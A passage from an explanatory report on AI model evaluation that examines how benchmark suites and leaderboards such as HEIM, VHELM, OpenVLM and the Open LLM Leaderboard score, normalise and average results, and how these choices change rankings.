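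The two rows for Stable Diffusion 1.4 differ only in the adaptation, since Promptist rewrites the prompts and passes them to the same model. Rewriting the prompts raises the win rate on aesthetics from 0.667 to 0.883 and lowers the win rate on quality from 0.88 to 0.04. Promptist learned to write prompts that lead to attractive pictures, and attractive pictures often don't look like photographs. HEIM sensibly lists the two as separate models, but this means that some of its 26 entries are ways of using a model. Another entry, Lexica Search, is a search engine for pictures that Stable Diffusion has already made.

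A win rate also doesn't show how good the images are in absolute terms. DALL-E 2 has a win rate of 1.0 on quality, but no model averaged more than 3 for photorealism on a scale from 1 ("AI-generated photo") to 5 ("Real photo"). Real photographs averaged 4.48. On average, then, people did not rate even the best model's images as more likely real than AI-generated. DALL-E 2's win rate on reasoning is 0.993, but it was correct only 47.2% of the time on one of the reasoning tests, which checks whether the right objects are present in the right number and position.

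A win rate also doesn't measure the size of a lead. GigaGAN scored 1.0 on efficiency by generating an image in 0.14 seconds, while ordinary Stable Diffusion took about 2 seconds. GigaGAN would still have scored 1.0 if it had been only a hundredth of a second faster than its rivals.

HEIM's summary table has 11 columns and no overall score. A plain average of the columns would put DALL-E 2 first, with 0.71. DALL-E mini would come fourth, with 0.63, largely because of its low gender bias and the best toxicity result of any model, although it wins only 0.28 of its comparisons on quality. The table leaves out multilinguality, so it doesn't show DALL-E 2's trouble with Hindi.

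### VHELM's nine aspects

VHELM kept HEIM's four-part chain but dropped human ratings to make the suite quick and cheap to run. It mapped 21 existing datasets, some of them altered, to nine aspects.

| Aspect | Datasets | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | Flickr30k, VQAv2, VizWiz, POPE | Exact match; model judge for Flickr30k |
| Knowledge | A-OKVQA, MME, MMMU, Vibe-Eval | Exact match; model judge for Vibe-Eval |
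| Reasoning | GQA, MathVista, Mementos, SEED-Bench, RealWorldQA | Exact match; model judge for Mementos |
| Bias | PAIRS | Exact match |
| Fairness | A-OKVQA and VQAv2 in African American English, Crossmodal-3600, FairFace, part of Bingo | Exact match; model judge for Crossmodal-3600 and Bingo |
| Multilinguality | A-OKVQA in four other languages, EXAMS-V, part of Bingo | Exact match; model judge for Bingo |
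| Robustness | A-OKVQA and VQAv2 with typing errors, Unicorn, part of Bingo | Exact match; model judge for Bingo |
| Toxicity | Hateful Memes | Exact match |
| Safety | MM-SafetyBench | Share of replies that a classifier finds toxic |

For exact match, a program compares the model's answer with the correct one. The team turned as many questions as it could into multiple choice to allow this. Five datasets need free-form answers, which a model judge, Prometheus-Vision, rates from 1 to 5 by how close they are to a reference answer. Its scores correlate with people's, but *VHELM* includes examples of the judge's mistakes.

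Exact match is cheap and consistent, but it partly tests whether a model follows instructions about format. The open model IDEFICS-instruct 80B scored 0.001 on VQAv2, which asks about ordinary photographs, and 0.729 on POPE, where the answers are yes or no. The model can almost certainly interpret the pictures in VQAv2 to some extent. The VHELM team examined the open models' replies and found that many ignored the instruction to give a single option or number and wrote long sentences instead. This is a real failure for a company that feeds the answers into other software, but it hardly matters to a person who only wants to know what is in a photograph.

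VHELM defines safety as refusing to give harmful answers, but its safety metric looks for toxic language in the reply. In one test, a model is shown a fake weight-loss pill and asked for detailed steps to market it. A model that wrote a polite and competent marketing plan would probably pass. The test also barely separates the models, since nearly all of them scored 0 or 0.001.

The team tested 22 models in September 2024, with at most 1,000 questions per scenario. It ranked them by mean win rate, which averages each model's win rates over the main metrics. This score depends on which other models are in the list, which gives it some odd formal properties. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o came first with 0.793, followed by the August version with 0.766 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with 0.720.

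A mean win rate can hide large differences on a single dataset. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku have nearly equal mean win rates of 0.470, 0.466 and 0.447. PAIRS shows pictures of people and asks, for instance, whether somebody is a dentist or a dental hygienist, with "unclear" as one of the options. Opus answered correctly 58.7% of the time, Sonnet 13.0% and Haiku 8.0%. PAIRS is the only dataset for bias, so even a gap of 50 points barely affects the overall order. The version of GPT-4o that ranked first overall was behind five other models on PAIRS.

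The nine aspects also overlap more than the table shows. A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need some outside knowledge, is used to test four of them, in its original form and with altered wording. A model that is good at A-OKVQA therefore has an advantage in several columns. The VHELM team also concedes that questions in African American English could count as either fairness or robustness.

*HEMM* (Liang, Goindani and colleagues, 2024), another suite for vision-language models, preserves the size of the gaps between models' scores, which a win rate discards. It tests 11 models on 30 datasets and rescales the scores on each dataset so that the worst model gets 0 and the reference answer gets 1. If the worst model scores 20 and the reference answer 100, a model with 60 gets 0.5. The rescaled scores still depend on which models are included. If a new model scores 0 on the same dataset, the model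 with 60 rises to 0.6 without having changed.

### The OpenVLM Leaderboard

The OpenVLM Leaderboard uses a simpler method, putting every score on a scale from 0 to 100 and taking the plain average. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the software behind it, which now supports more than 450 model configurations and 330 tests. The main leaderboard uses eight of those tests: MMBench for general ability, MMStar, MMMU for examination questions, MathVista for mathematics, HallusionBench for illusions and invented details, AI2D for diagrams, OCRBench for reading text, and MMVet for open-ended answers.

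SenseNova-V6-5-Pro, from the Chinese company SenseTime, led in September 2025 with a score of 82.2. Its OCRBench result was 885 out of 1,000, which becomes 88.5 when rescaled to 100, and its other seven scores ranged from 66.7 to 90.2. Without the rescaling, OCRBench would have counted for more than the other seven combined.

The software accepts more answer formats than VHELM's. It first searches the reply for the label or wording of an option. If it finds neither, it can use a language model to pick the option closest to the reply. A wordy model such as IDEFICS would presumably score higher under this rule, but the language model picking the option can make mistakes.

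The software also has a stricter circular mode that reduces credit for guessing. It presents a four-option question four times, moving each option along by one place each time, and gives credit only if the model is right all four times. A model that always picks A would normally score about 25%, but it scores zero in this mode because the correct answer is in first place only once. A model that guesses independently at random each time would get credit for an average of one question in 256.

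In the September 2025 table, GPT-5 came fifth with an average of 79.9 and had the highest MMMU score in the top ten, at 81.8. BlueLM-2.6-3B, which has only 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), came eighth with an average of 78.4. It was 19.4 points behind GPT-5 on MMMU but made up most of the difference on other tests, including MMStar and OCRBench. Duan and colleagues call the average a reliable indicator of general capability. That seems too strong, since the two models' averages differ by only 1.5 points despite the large gap on MMMU.

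Oh (2026), in *Position*, tested how stable the ranking was on the same date, using the top 20 models and 29 of the leaderboard's datasets. For each pair of models, Oh checked whether the one with the better average won on more than 60% of the datasets, whether its lead was more than negligible compared with the variation between datasets, and whether it would stay ahead after the removal of any five datasets. Of the 190 pairs, 42% failed at least one test, most often the last. That test is demanding because it removes the five datasets that most favor the leader. Still, a buyer choosing between two models near the top should look at their scores on individual datasets.

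### Vision suites in 2026

All eight tests on the main OpenVLM list are public, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Duan and colleagues have since added a ranking that uses unpublished questions to test perception, spatial understanding, charts and other infographics, reasoning, and creative writing about pictures. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 66.62, just ahead of the open model Qwen3.5-397B with 65.41. SenseNova-V6-5-Pro, which had led on the public tests five months earlier, came fifth with 55.61. The new ranking tested different abilities and most of the competitors were different, so the drop doesn't prove that SenseNova had trained on the public questions.

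The abilities vary widely in difficulty. The highest score for spatial understanding was 42.0, while the highest for creative writing was 91.97, from Claude Opus 4.6, which scored only 42.0 for perception. The overall score is not a plain average. GPT-5.4's five scores average 52.74, but its published overall score is 51.55, so the scores must be weighted in some other way. Because neither the weighting nor the questions are public, outsiders cannot fully check the results.

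*ocrbench v2* (2026) deals only with text in images. Its overall score is the plain average of scores for eight abilities, such as recognising words, extracting information and doing calculations. In the March 2026 table, KDL Frontier led with 68.1, NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 Nano Omni had 65.8 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 63.4. Gemini was well ahead of Nemotron at spotting, which means locating text in an image and reading it (80.8 to 54.2), but finished behind because of calculation, where it scored 49.7 and Nemotron 86.9. Somebody who only needs to find and read street signs should probably prefer Gemini despite its lower average.

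### A trained judge for pictures

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *Qwen-Image-Bench* to get close to expert human ratings of image-generation models at the cost of an automated metric. The suite has 1,000 prompts, each in Chinese and English, and half of them are long. It scores models on five "pillars". Quality, aesthetics and alignment also appear in HEIM. The other two are real-world fidelity, which includes factual and physical accuracy, and creative generation, which includes design work and text inside pictures. The pillars are divided into 23 narrower abilities, and those into 56 specific points to check. Toxicity and speed, which were separate aspects in HEIM, are not pillars here.

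To train the judge, Li and colleagues had 80 people with art-school degrees mark pictures. At least three people marked each picture, without knowing which model had made it. Li and colleagues then trained an existing model, Qwen3.6-27B, on more than 130,000 of these marked examples. The judge rates each point that applies to a picture as fail, pass or excellent, which score 0, 60 and 100. A pass scores 60 because Li and colleagues think that avoiding a bad picture matters more to users than turning an acceptable one into an excellent one. A model that gets a pass on every point therefore scores 60, while one that is excellent on half the points and fails the rest scores 50, though the two would tie if a pass scored 50.

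The software averages these marks in stages, from points to abilities, from abilities to pillars, and from pillars to one score per picture. The model's overall score is the average over all its pictures. Averaging in stages gives some points more weight than others. Suppose two abilities apply within a pillar, one with a single point that scores 0 and the other with three points that all score 100. The pillar gets 50, whereas a plain average of the four points would be 75.

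The judge ranked 18 models in nearly the same order as senior human experts, with a rank correlation of 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones. These figures are much more encouraging than HEIM's, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The correlation across models can be high even if the judge is often wrong about single pictures, because many errors cancel out in the averages.

GPT Image 2 came first on the Chinese prompts with 64.69 and led on all five pillars, while Google's Nano Banana 2.0 was second with 59.82. The models differed least on quality, with scores from 48.44 to 58.65, and most on creative generation, from 44.67 to 75.23. Creative generation therefore affects the ranking most, even though the pillars have equal weight whenever they apply. Among the individual points tested, the models differed most on rendering text accurately inside a picture. Anatomy was the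 hardest point, with a top score of only 20.9.

Li and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The company designed the suite, trained the judge from one of its own models, and entered three of its own image models in the ranking. The best of them, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, came fifth, which would be unexpected if the test were rigged, and others can check the results because the prompts and the judge are public. The greater risk is that Alibaba could train its next model to score well with this judge, since Li and colleagues also recommend the suite as a signal for improving image models. A high score from the same judge would then mean much less.

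## How a model's answers become a score on one task

Even when a multiple-choice test comes with an answer key, an evaluation harness has to turn each question into a prompt, get a response from the model and work out which option the model chose. Any of these steps can change a model's score, and some of them change the ranking.

### One question in three programs

One of MMLU's questions on US foreign policy asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer, option A, is that it damaged support for the American model of political economy and capitalism. In 2023, Hugging Face used this question to show how three programs could produce very different MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B.

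Each program normally puts five solved examples before the question and fits everything into a template, a fixed pattern of text. The templates were nearly the same. The original MMLU program starts with a line naming the subject, and HELM adds "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's harness left out the subject line and put "Choices:" above the options.

The programs differed much more in how they read off the model's answer:

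- The original program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest. It ignores every other token, even one with a higher probability.
- HELM's program has the model write its most probable token, and marks the answer right only if that token is "A".
- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

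All three programs then computed accuracy. The first two methods gave similar scores, while the third lowered the scores of the strong models and raised those of the weakest. GPT-NeoX-20B, for instance, rose from 26.2% with the original program to 33.3% with the harness. LLaMA-7B scored almost 10 points higher than Falcon-7B with the original program, but less than a point lower with the harness.

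Hugging Face considered choosing the program with the highest average score, which was the original one, to bring out as much of each model's ability as possible. However, that program limits a model to four letters, which may help weak models too much. It also needs the models' probabilities, which many companies don't reveal, so when Mai and Liang reran MMLU in 2024, they read only the text that models wrote.

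Mai and Liang's scores were within two points of the developers' own for nearly all the open models, but 4.0 points lower for GPT-4 and 5.0 points lower for Claude 2.1. Claude 2.1 beats the open model Mixtral 8x22B by 78.5% to 77.6% in the developers' figures but loses to it by 73.5% to 77.8% in Mai and Liang's. The prompts may not explain all of these gaps, since OpenAI tested an internal version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not use.

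### Showing the options together or one at a time

A harness can show the model all the options at once, as in an exam, and ask for the letter of the correct one. Liang and colleagues call this the joint method. In the separate method, the harness attaches each option to the question on its own and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

Probabilities for whole answers need some care. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so harnesses add up their logarithms. These are never above zero, and every extra token usually lowers the total, which counts against long answers. Some answers are also common phrases that would be fairly probable after any question. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare two corrections. One divides the total by the number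 of characters in the answer, and the other subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question. In this invented example, each rule picks a different option:

| | Log-probability after the question | Characters | Per character | Log-probability without the question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | **−6** | 12 | −0.50 | −5 | −1 |
| Option B | −8 | 40 | **−0.20** | −8 | 0 |
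| Option C | −9 | 20 | −0.45 | −13 | **+4** |

In HELM's experiments, Meta's OPT (175B) scored 79.1% on HellaSwag with the separate method, 54.8% with the separate method corrected for how probable each option is by itself, and 30.2% with the joint method. The first score put it among the most accurate models, and the last is close to what guessing would give. In HellaSwag, the model picks the text that best continues a passage, so it makes sense that treating the options as continuations works well. All six models tested did best with the separate method and worst with the joint one.

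On OpenBookQA, the school science test, the best method depended on the model:

| Method | OPT (175B) | Anthropic-LM v4-s3 (52B) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, corrected | 58.6% | 55.8% | OPT by 2.8 |
| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% | OPT by 0.2 |
| Joint | 30.9% | 69.6% | Anthropic by 38.7 |
| Each model's best | 58.6% | 69.6% | Anthropic by 11.0 |

An operator using either separate method would report that the two models were about equal, while one using the joint method would report that OPT could barely do the test. Anthropic's model probably did well with the joint method because Anthropic had trained it to follow instructions, while OPT had no such training. If so, the 38.7-point gap partly reflects how well the models handle an exam format. Still, the joint method is closer to how people now use models, so it isn't obviously the wrong choice.

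### Small changes to the prompt

The wording around a question can affect the score as much as the method does. Liang and colleagues tried several prompt formats on NaturalQuestions, with the Wikipedia passage included. One format gave Anthropic's model 67.3% but cut BLOOM, a large open multilingual model, from about 60% to 8.5%. They suspect that some formats interact badly with how a particular model splits text into tokens.

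The solved examples also affect scores. Most of the models that Liang and colleagues tested did clearly better with one example than with none, but further examples gave no consistent benefit. The researchers also ran each test with three different sets of examples. For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst run was under 3 points. Scores varied much more on NaturalQuestions with the passage, where OpenAI's davinci scored 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers.

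Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ranked 11 open models on MMLU and found that small changes to the test made some rise or fall by as many as eight places. In one experiment, they moved the correct answer to the same position in every question. Llama-2-7B normally scored 41.8%, but 66.4% when the answer was always A and 23.4% when it was always D. Microsoft's Phi-2 stayed between 50.2% and 56.5% wherever the answer was. A test with more As than Ds in its key would therefore favour Llama-2-7B over Phi-2 for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

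They also shuffled the options in three subjects, after checking that no option referred to another by its letter. Five of the 11 models changed rank, and Yi-6B fell from third to ninth. The top two, Yi-34B and Llama-2-70B, kept their places. Replacing the option letters with rare symbols also changed the ranking, as did switching to a version of the separate method.

The ranking hardly moved when Alzahrani and colleagues instead removed the subject from the instructions, replaced "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:", or took the solved examples from a different subject. The changes that did alter the ranking mostly affected how the model had to identify an option. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend showing the model all the options but comparing the probabilities of the options' full texts rather than their letters. This reduced the bias towards particular positions but did not remove it.

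### Finding the answer in the text

Reading written answers avoids some of these problems, but the harness then needs rules for where an answer ends and what counts as correct. In the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the harness cut off answers to GSM8K mathematics problems at the first colon. A model that started with "Let's work through this step by step:" would have got no credit, because its answer ended before the working began. Hugging Face found that this rule had unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models. Several, mostly from the Chinese company 01-ai, had scored 0 on GSM8K but did well on the harder problems in version 2.

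In the Hugging Face discussion thread *About GSM8K Scores*, staff also reported a bug that had made scores much too low for about 150 models, which they tested again. Hugging Face had used a single version of the harness to keep the comparison between models consistent. This also left old mistakes in place, and people who reran the tests with a newer version got different results.

Version 2 had a bigger problem with its mathematics test, which used 1,324 competition problems. The solved examples showed models how to end their answers, with a sentence that began "Final answer is" and finished with "I hope it is correct." Software then looked for that sentence, converted the answer into a mathematical expression and compared it with the key. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at each step, including these:

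| Step | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | "So it's 1/9" | The expected sentence was missing, so the software found no answer |
| Converting it | 100% | The software could not interpret the percent sign |
| Comparing it | 1/3 and 0.333333 | The software did not allow for rounding |

In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes asked why the chat version of an Alibaba model did so much worse at mathematics than the version without chat training. Hugging Face's staff replied that the chat version didn't follow the format in the examples.

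In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models on its leaderboard with a better answer checker. Models gained an average of 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for those from DeepSeek, which usually put their answers in a box that the old software couldn't read. NVIDIA's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. In the overall ranking, which averaged six tests, the top four stayed the same, but many other models rose by 200 places or more. The faulty scores had been in place for about eight months, and the leaderboard closed a month after the correction.

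Like exact match in VHELM, the old rule partly tested whether a model followed the requested format. That is a useful skill, but the leaderboard already tested instruction following with IFEval, so the old rule in effect counted formatting twice. Readers would also have assumed that the mathematics column measured mathematics.

### How much of the problem is bad marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid marking causes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six tests, using 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the replies with the usual automatic rules, where these existed, and with a model judge that was given the question, the correct answer and the reply. On ARC's harder questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the usual rule ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of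 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

Rankings also became more stable. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC. On the MATH test, rankings were already very stable (0.96) when ordinary software that recognised equivalent expressions scored the answers, so a model judge isn't always necessary.

This is good evidence that marking is a large part of the problem, but it doesn't show that prompts hardly matter. On the multiple-choice tests, the usual rule compared probabilities while the judge marked written answers, so the comparison changed two things at once. On GPQA, the correlation among the four open models was only 0.50 even with the judge. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The model was right every time or wrong every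 time on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA. So the wording changes many individual answers, but the gains and losses seem mostly to cancel out in the total.

### Model judges

The judge in that study only had to decide whether a reply matched a known answer, which is a fairly easy task. Replacing Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge hardly changed the scores on ARC. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses a judge in the same way. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, an "Equality Checker LLM" marks replies to the 1,000 open-answer questions of HLE-Diamond, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning that makes up 10% of the index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models that August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

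Rating the quality of a reply is harder than matching it to an answer key, and gives the judge more freedom. *HELM Capabilities* uses WildBench to rate replies in dialogue. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests changes to a judge's instructions that ought to make little difference, such as listing the possible scores in a different order, relabelling them, or giving a different reference answer. These changes shifted the scores, more for some judges than for others. The paper recommends listing the scores from highest to lowest, labelling them with letters or Roman numerals, and showing the judge an answer that deserves full marks. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides a benchmark that measures how sensitive judges are to their prompts.

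So using a model judge moves some of the prompt problem from the model under test to the judge. This may be a good trade for a ranking, because a judge that is slightly too strict with every model doesn't change their order. Biases matter most when they help some models more than others, such as a preference for long replies or for a style like the judge's own. Averaging three judges, as HELM Capabilities does, should reduce the effect of any one judge's quirks but won't remove a preference that all three share.

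### The same prompt for everyone, or the best one for each

HELM gives every model the same prompt where it can, and Liang and colleagues kept those prompts simple. They think of a prompt as something a user types, and they think developers should build models that respond well to ordinary requests without "model-specific incantations". Using a common prompt also prevents a developer from gaining an advantage by searching longer for a good one.

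The same prompt can suit one model much better than another. For example, HELM tested T0++ with five solved examples, although T0++'s developers had designed it to work with none. Liang and colleagues suggest that developers state how others should test their models.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured what a common prompt can hide. They ran six models on seven tests, starting with a HELM prompt that had no solved examples and didn't ask for any reasoning. They then tried asking the model to reason step by step, and used software to search for better instructions and examples. The software never saw the test questions during its search. With each model's best prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 6 points, and the ranking changed on five of the seven tests. Three of the reversals were:

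| Test | HELM's prompt | Each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3-mini 77.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.6%, o3-mini 78.4% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.0%, GPT-4o 81.1% | GPT-4o 90.7%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.2% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3-mini 34.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35.3%, o3-mini 34.7% |

Some of these leads are small enough to be due to chance, and o3-mini still had the best average rank across the seven tests. But the 13-point gap on MedCalc-Bench disappeared, probably because giving both models a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning had handicapped only Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI built o3-mini to reason before it answers, whatever the prompt says, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as tested here, reasoned at length only when asked.

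This seems like a strong argument against HELM's prompt but a much weaker one against common prompts in general. Averaged over all models and tests, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 66.2% when every model got the same request to reason step by step, and 66.3% with the more elaborate searches, so nearly all of the benefit came from a better common prompt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, takes a similar approach on several tests, including GPQA. It asks every model to reason step by step and gives no solved examples, but leaves each model at its developer's default temperature. It also publishes the full record of each run, so readers can check whether a low score came from wrong answers or marking errors.

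A company that plans to spend weeks tuning a prompt for one job has more reason to care about each model's best result. For a public ranking, it is probably better to use the same prompt for every model, with room for reasoning, and a marking rule that accepts any clear answer.

That still leaves many details to settle, and there is no answer key for which setup is right. Qian and colleagues studied this problem for developers who train several small models on different collections of text to find out which collection is best. They scored six Norwegian models under two defensible setups, which differed in how they presented the options, what they measured and how they averaged the tasks. Of the 15 pairs of models, 12 came out in the opposite order, and the model that ranked first under one setup ranked last under the other.

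Qian and colleagues chose between setups by checking whether scores rose during training, whether they were clearly above guessing, and whether the ranking stayed steady between training stages. They used 26 small models and 80 tasks in four languages. Five solved examples beat none in 70% of comparisons, and several prompts worked better than one. Showing the options separately worked best for the small models, but its advantage shrank in three larger ones. The advantage also shrank for a metric that gives credit for the probability of the correct answer, which beat the alternatives in 93% of comparisons for the small models and 63% for the larger ones.

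These checks can't show that a setup measures the right thing, because a test could give steady scores while measuring only a very narrow skill. The models were also only partly trained and had no chat training, so the advice on answer formats may not apply to the chat models on most leaderboards. The advice to use several prompts is more likely to carry over, since it held for both the small and the larger models, but every extra prompt means running the whole test again.

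## Averaging scores across tasks

The simplest way to turn a score table into a ranking is to average each model's row. In the invented table of three models, Model A scores 60 on the two-option quiz, 70 in mathematics and 20 in translation, which averages 50.0. Model B (80, 45 and 22) averages 49.0, and Model C (70, 50 and 25) averages 48.3. Model A ranks first even though it has the lowest scores on the quiz and in translation.

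A beats B by 25 points in mathematics but loses by 20 on the quiz and 2 in translation, which leaves A 3 points ahead in total, or 1 on average. Adding these differences only makes sense if a point is worth the same on every task. That is doubtful for translation, because a good translation can differ a lot from the reference wording, and on some metrics even excellent systems never come near 100. If the operator tripled the translation scores to use more of the scale, C would lead with 65.0, followed by B with 63.7 and A with 63.3, the reverse of the original order. *What are the best systems?* (2022) reports the same effect with simulated scores, where doubling the scores on a single task badly upset a ranking by means but did not change rankings that used only the order of the models on each task.

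Tasks on which the models' scores differ widely also affect the ranking more than their share of the average suggests. The example scores range over 25 points in mathematics and 20 on the quiz, but only 5 in translation. Dropping translation would not change the order, but dropping mathematics would put A last. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a related effect, in which simple averaging gives extra weight to tasks with more room for improvement. A test that has become too easy has less influence than its share. If all the leading models score between 95 and 97 on a test that makes up a tenth of the average, their averages can differ by at most 0.2 points because of it.

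A test whose scores are more spread out has more influence on an average ranking. This is reasonable when the test separates models well, but scores can also be spread out for bad reasons. On the Open LLM Leaderboard's mathematics test, some of the spread came from models that gave correct answers in a format the scoring software couldn't read, and the average treated the points they lost like any others.

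### Correcting for guessing

Version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard averaged raw scores, as Hugging Face's staff confirmed to the user Abulaphia, in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?* Version 2 first rescaled each score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

Normalised score = 100 × max(0, score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Here "chance" is the score that guessing would give, such as 50 on a two-option quiz. The "max" turns any score below chance into 0.

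The quiz scores of 60, 80 and 70 become 20, 60 and 40, while the mathematics and translation scores stay the same because guessing scores 0 on both. The means are now 36.7 for A, 42.3 for B and 38.3 for C, so B leads and A drops from first to last, although none of their answers changed.

The order changes because the division stretches a range of 50 points to 100, which doubles every gap on the quiz. B's lead over A on that task grows from 20 points to 40. Subtracting 50 first does not affect the order, because it lowers every model's quiz score by the same amount. Keeping the raw scores and giving the quiz twice the weight of each other task, or half of the total weight, would produce the same order. A much smaller adjustment would have been enough, since B overtakes A once a quiz point counts for more than 1.15 times a point on another task.

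Normalising scores for guessing makes sense because the result estimates how many questions the model could answer, which is roughly what a score on free-answer mathematics already measures. For example, a model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions in a two-option quiz and guesses the rest will get about half of the remaining 40% right and score about 80. The formula turns that 80 back into 60. The estimate is less accurate for real models, because they can often rule out some options without knowing the answer. The correction also doesn't help with translation, where guessing isn't the problem.

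Normalisation can also change which tests look hard. Hugging Face found that MATH and MMLU-Pro had the lowest raw averages in version 2, but MATH and GPQA had the lowest after normalisation, because most models scored close to chance on GPQA. A raw score of 30 becomes 6.7 on GPQA, which has four options per question, and 22.2 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten.

The normalisation in Open LLM Leaderboard v2 gives extra weight to tests based on their number of answer options, not on how well models do. A raw point above chance counts for 2 normalised points on a two-option test, 1.33 with four options, 1.11 with ten and 1 with free answers, so a very easy two-option quiz gets more extra weight than a ten-option test that every model fails. Alina Lozovskaia, one of the leaderboard's maintainers, therefore isn't quite right when she says in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced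 AI Model Comparison* that the method gives more weight to tests on which models perform close to random.

When a test's subtasks have different chance levels, the leaderboard normalises each subtask separately and then averages the results, according to the reply to the user Ilyasch2 in *Raw results to normalized results*. MuSR, the test of long puzzles, has three subtasks: murder mysteries with two options, object placement with five and team allocation with three. Suppose a model scores 60, 40 and 50 on them. Its normalised scores are 20, 25 and 25, which average 23.3. Object placement has a lower raw score than murder mysteries but a higher normalised score, because guessing would score 20 on it, compared with 50 on murder mysteries.

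The formula requires the correct chance level, and Hugging Face sometimes used an approximate one. It treated every MMLU-Pro question as having ten options, but ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% have between three and nine, and the maintainers agreed. Guessing on MMLU-Pro should therefore score between 10.2% and 14.0%, depending on how many options those questions have, so a model that only guessed could get up to about 4 normalised points. For MuSR object placement, staff told recojt in *Normalization for MuSR object placement* that they assumed five options throughout, although some questions have as few as two. These errors probably had little effect on the ranking, because they changed every model's score similarly, but they make a score of zero a less accurate marker of chance performance.

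### What the floor does

To show why normalisation matters, Hugging Face gives an example with two models and two hard tests, one with free answers and one with two options. Model A scores 0 and 52, and Model B scores 10 and 40. Hugging Face's post gives slightly different normalised scores from the ones its formula produces, which are used here:

| | Free answers | Two options | Raw mean | Normalised mean without the floor | Normalised mean with the floor |
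|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 52 | **26** | **2** | 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 25 | −5 | **5** |

B wins only because the floor raises its score on the two-option test from −20 to 0. Without the floor, normalising would have increased A's lead from 1 point to 7, because it doubles the gap on that test. Hugging Face, however, presents B's win as a result of normalising.

Whether the floor is fair depends on why B scored 40. Hugging Face calls it an unlucky random score, which is believable on a test of 100 questions. On a test of 1,000, guessing would almost never give a score so low, and it would be more likely that the model had misunderstood the task or that the software had failed to read many of its answers. The floor also helps models that guess, because it raises their below-chance scores to zero and leaves their above-chance scores unchanged. A model that guessed on 100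 two-option questions would average about 4 normalised points with the floor and 0 without it.

### Setting the scale by the models

Chance performance is a natural low end for a scale, but 100 isn't always a realistic high end. BIG-bench used a more general formula, (raw − low) / (high − low), in which the operator chooses both values for each task. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a good high value can be hard to determine, and instead estimates both values from the highest and lowest scores in repeated random resamples of the results.

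A simple version of this sets the worst model on each task to 0 and the best to 100. In the example table, it makes the narrow range of translation scores count as much as the wide range in mathematics, and C wins:

| | Plain mean | Guessing set to 0 | Worst model set to 0 and best to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **50.0** | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Model B | 49.0 | **42.3** | 46.7 |
| Model C | 48.3 | 38.3 | **56.7** |

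So three reasonable ways of averaging the same nine scores give three different winners. The last one, like HEMM's rescaling, makes a model's score depend on its competitors, so adding a model can change the order of those already listed. Suppose Model D is added, scoring 60 on the quiz, 45 in mathematics and 0 in translation. It is worse than C on every task, but its 0 widens the range of translation scores, which shrinks C's advantage there after rescaling. C falls from first to third with 56.7, behind B with 62.7 and A with 60.0. Normalising by chance avoids this, because the chance score depends on the number of options in a question, which stays the same when a model is added.

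### The weights of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Every average has weights, even if they are all equal. The weights of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are public and change often. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on 27 October. It has nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the total.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
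|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete tasks from long business projects, using many source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office workflows across simulated apps | 5% |
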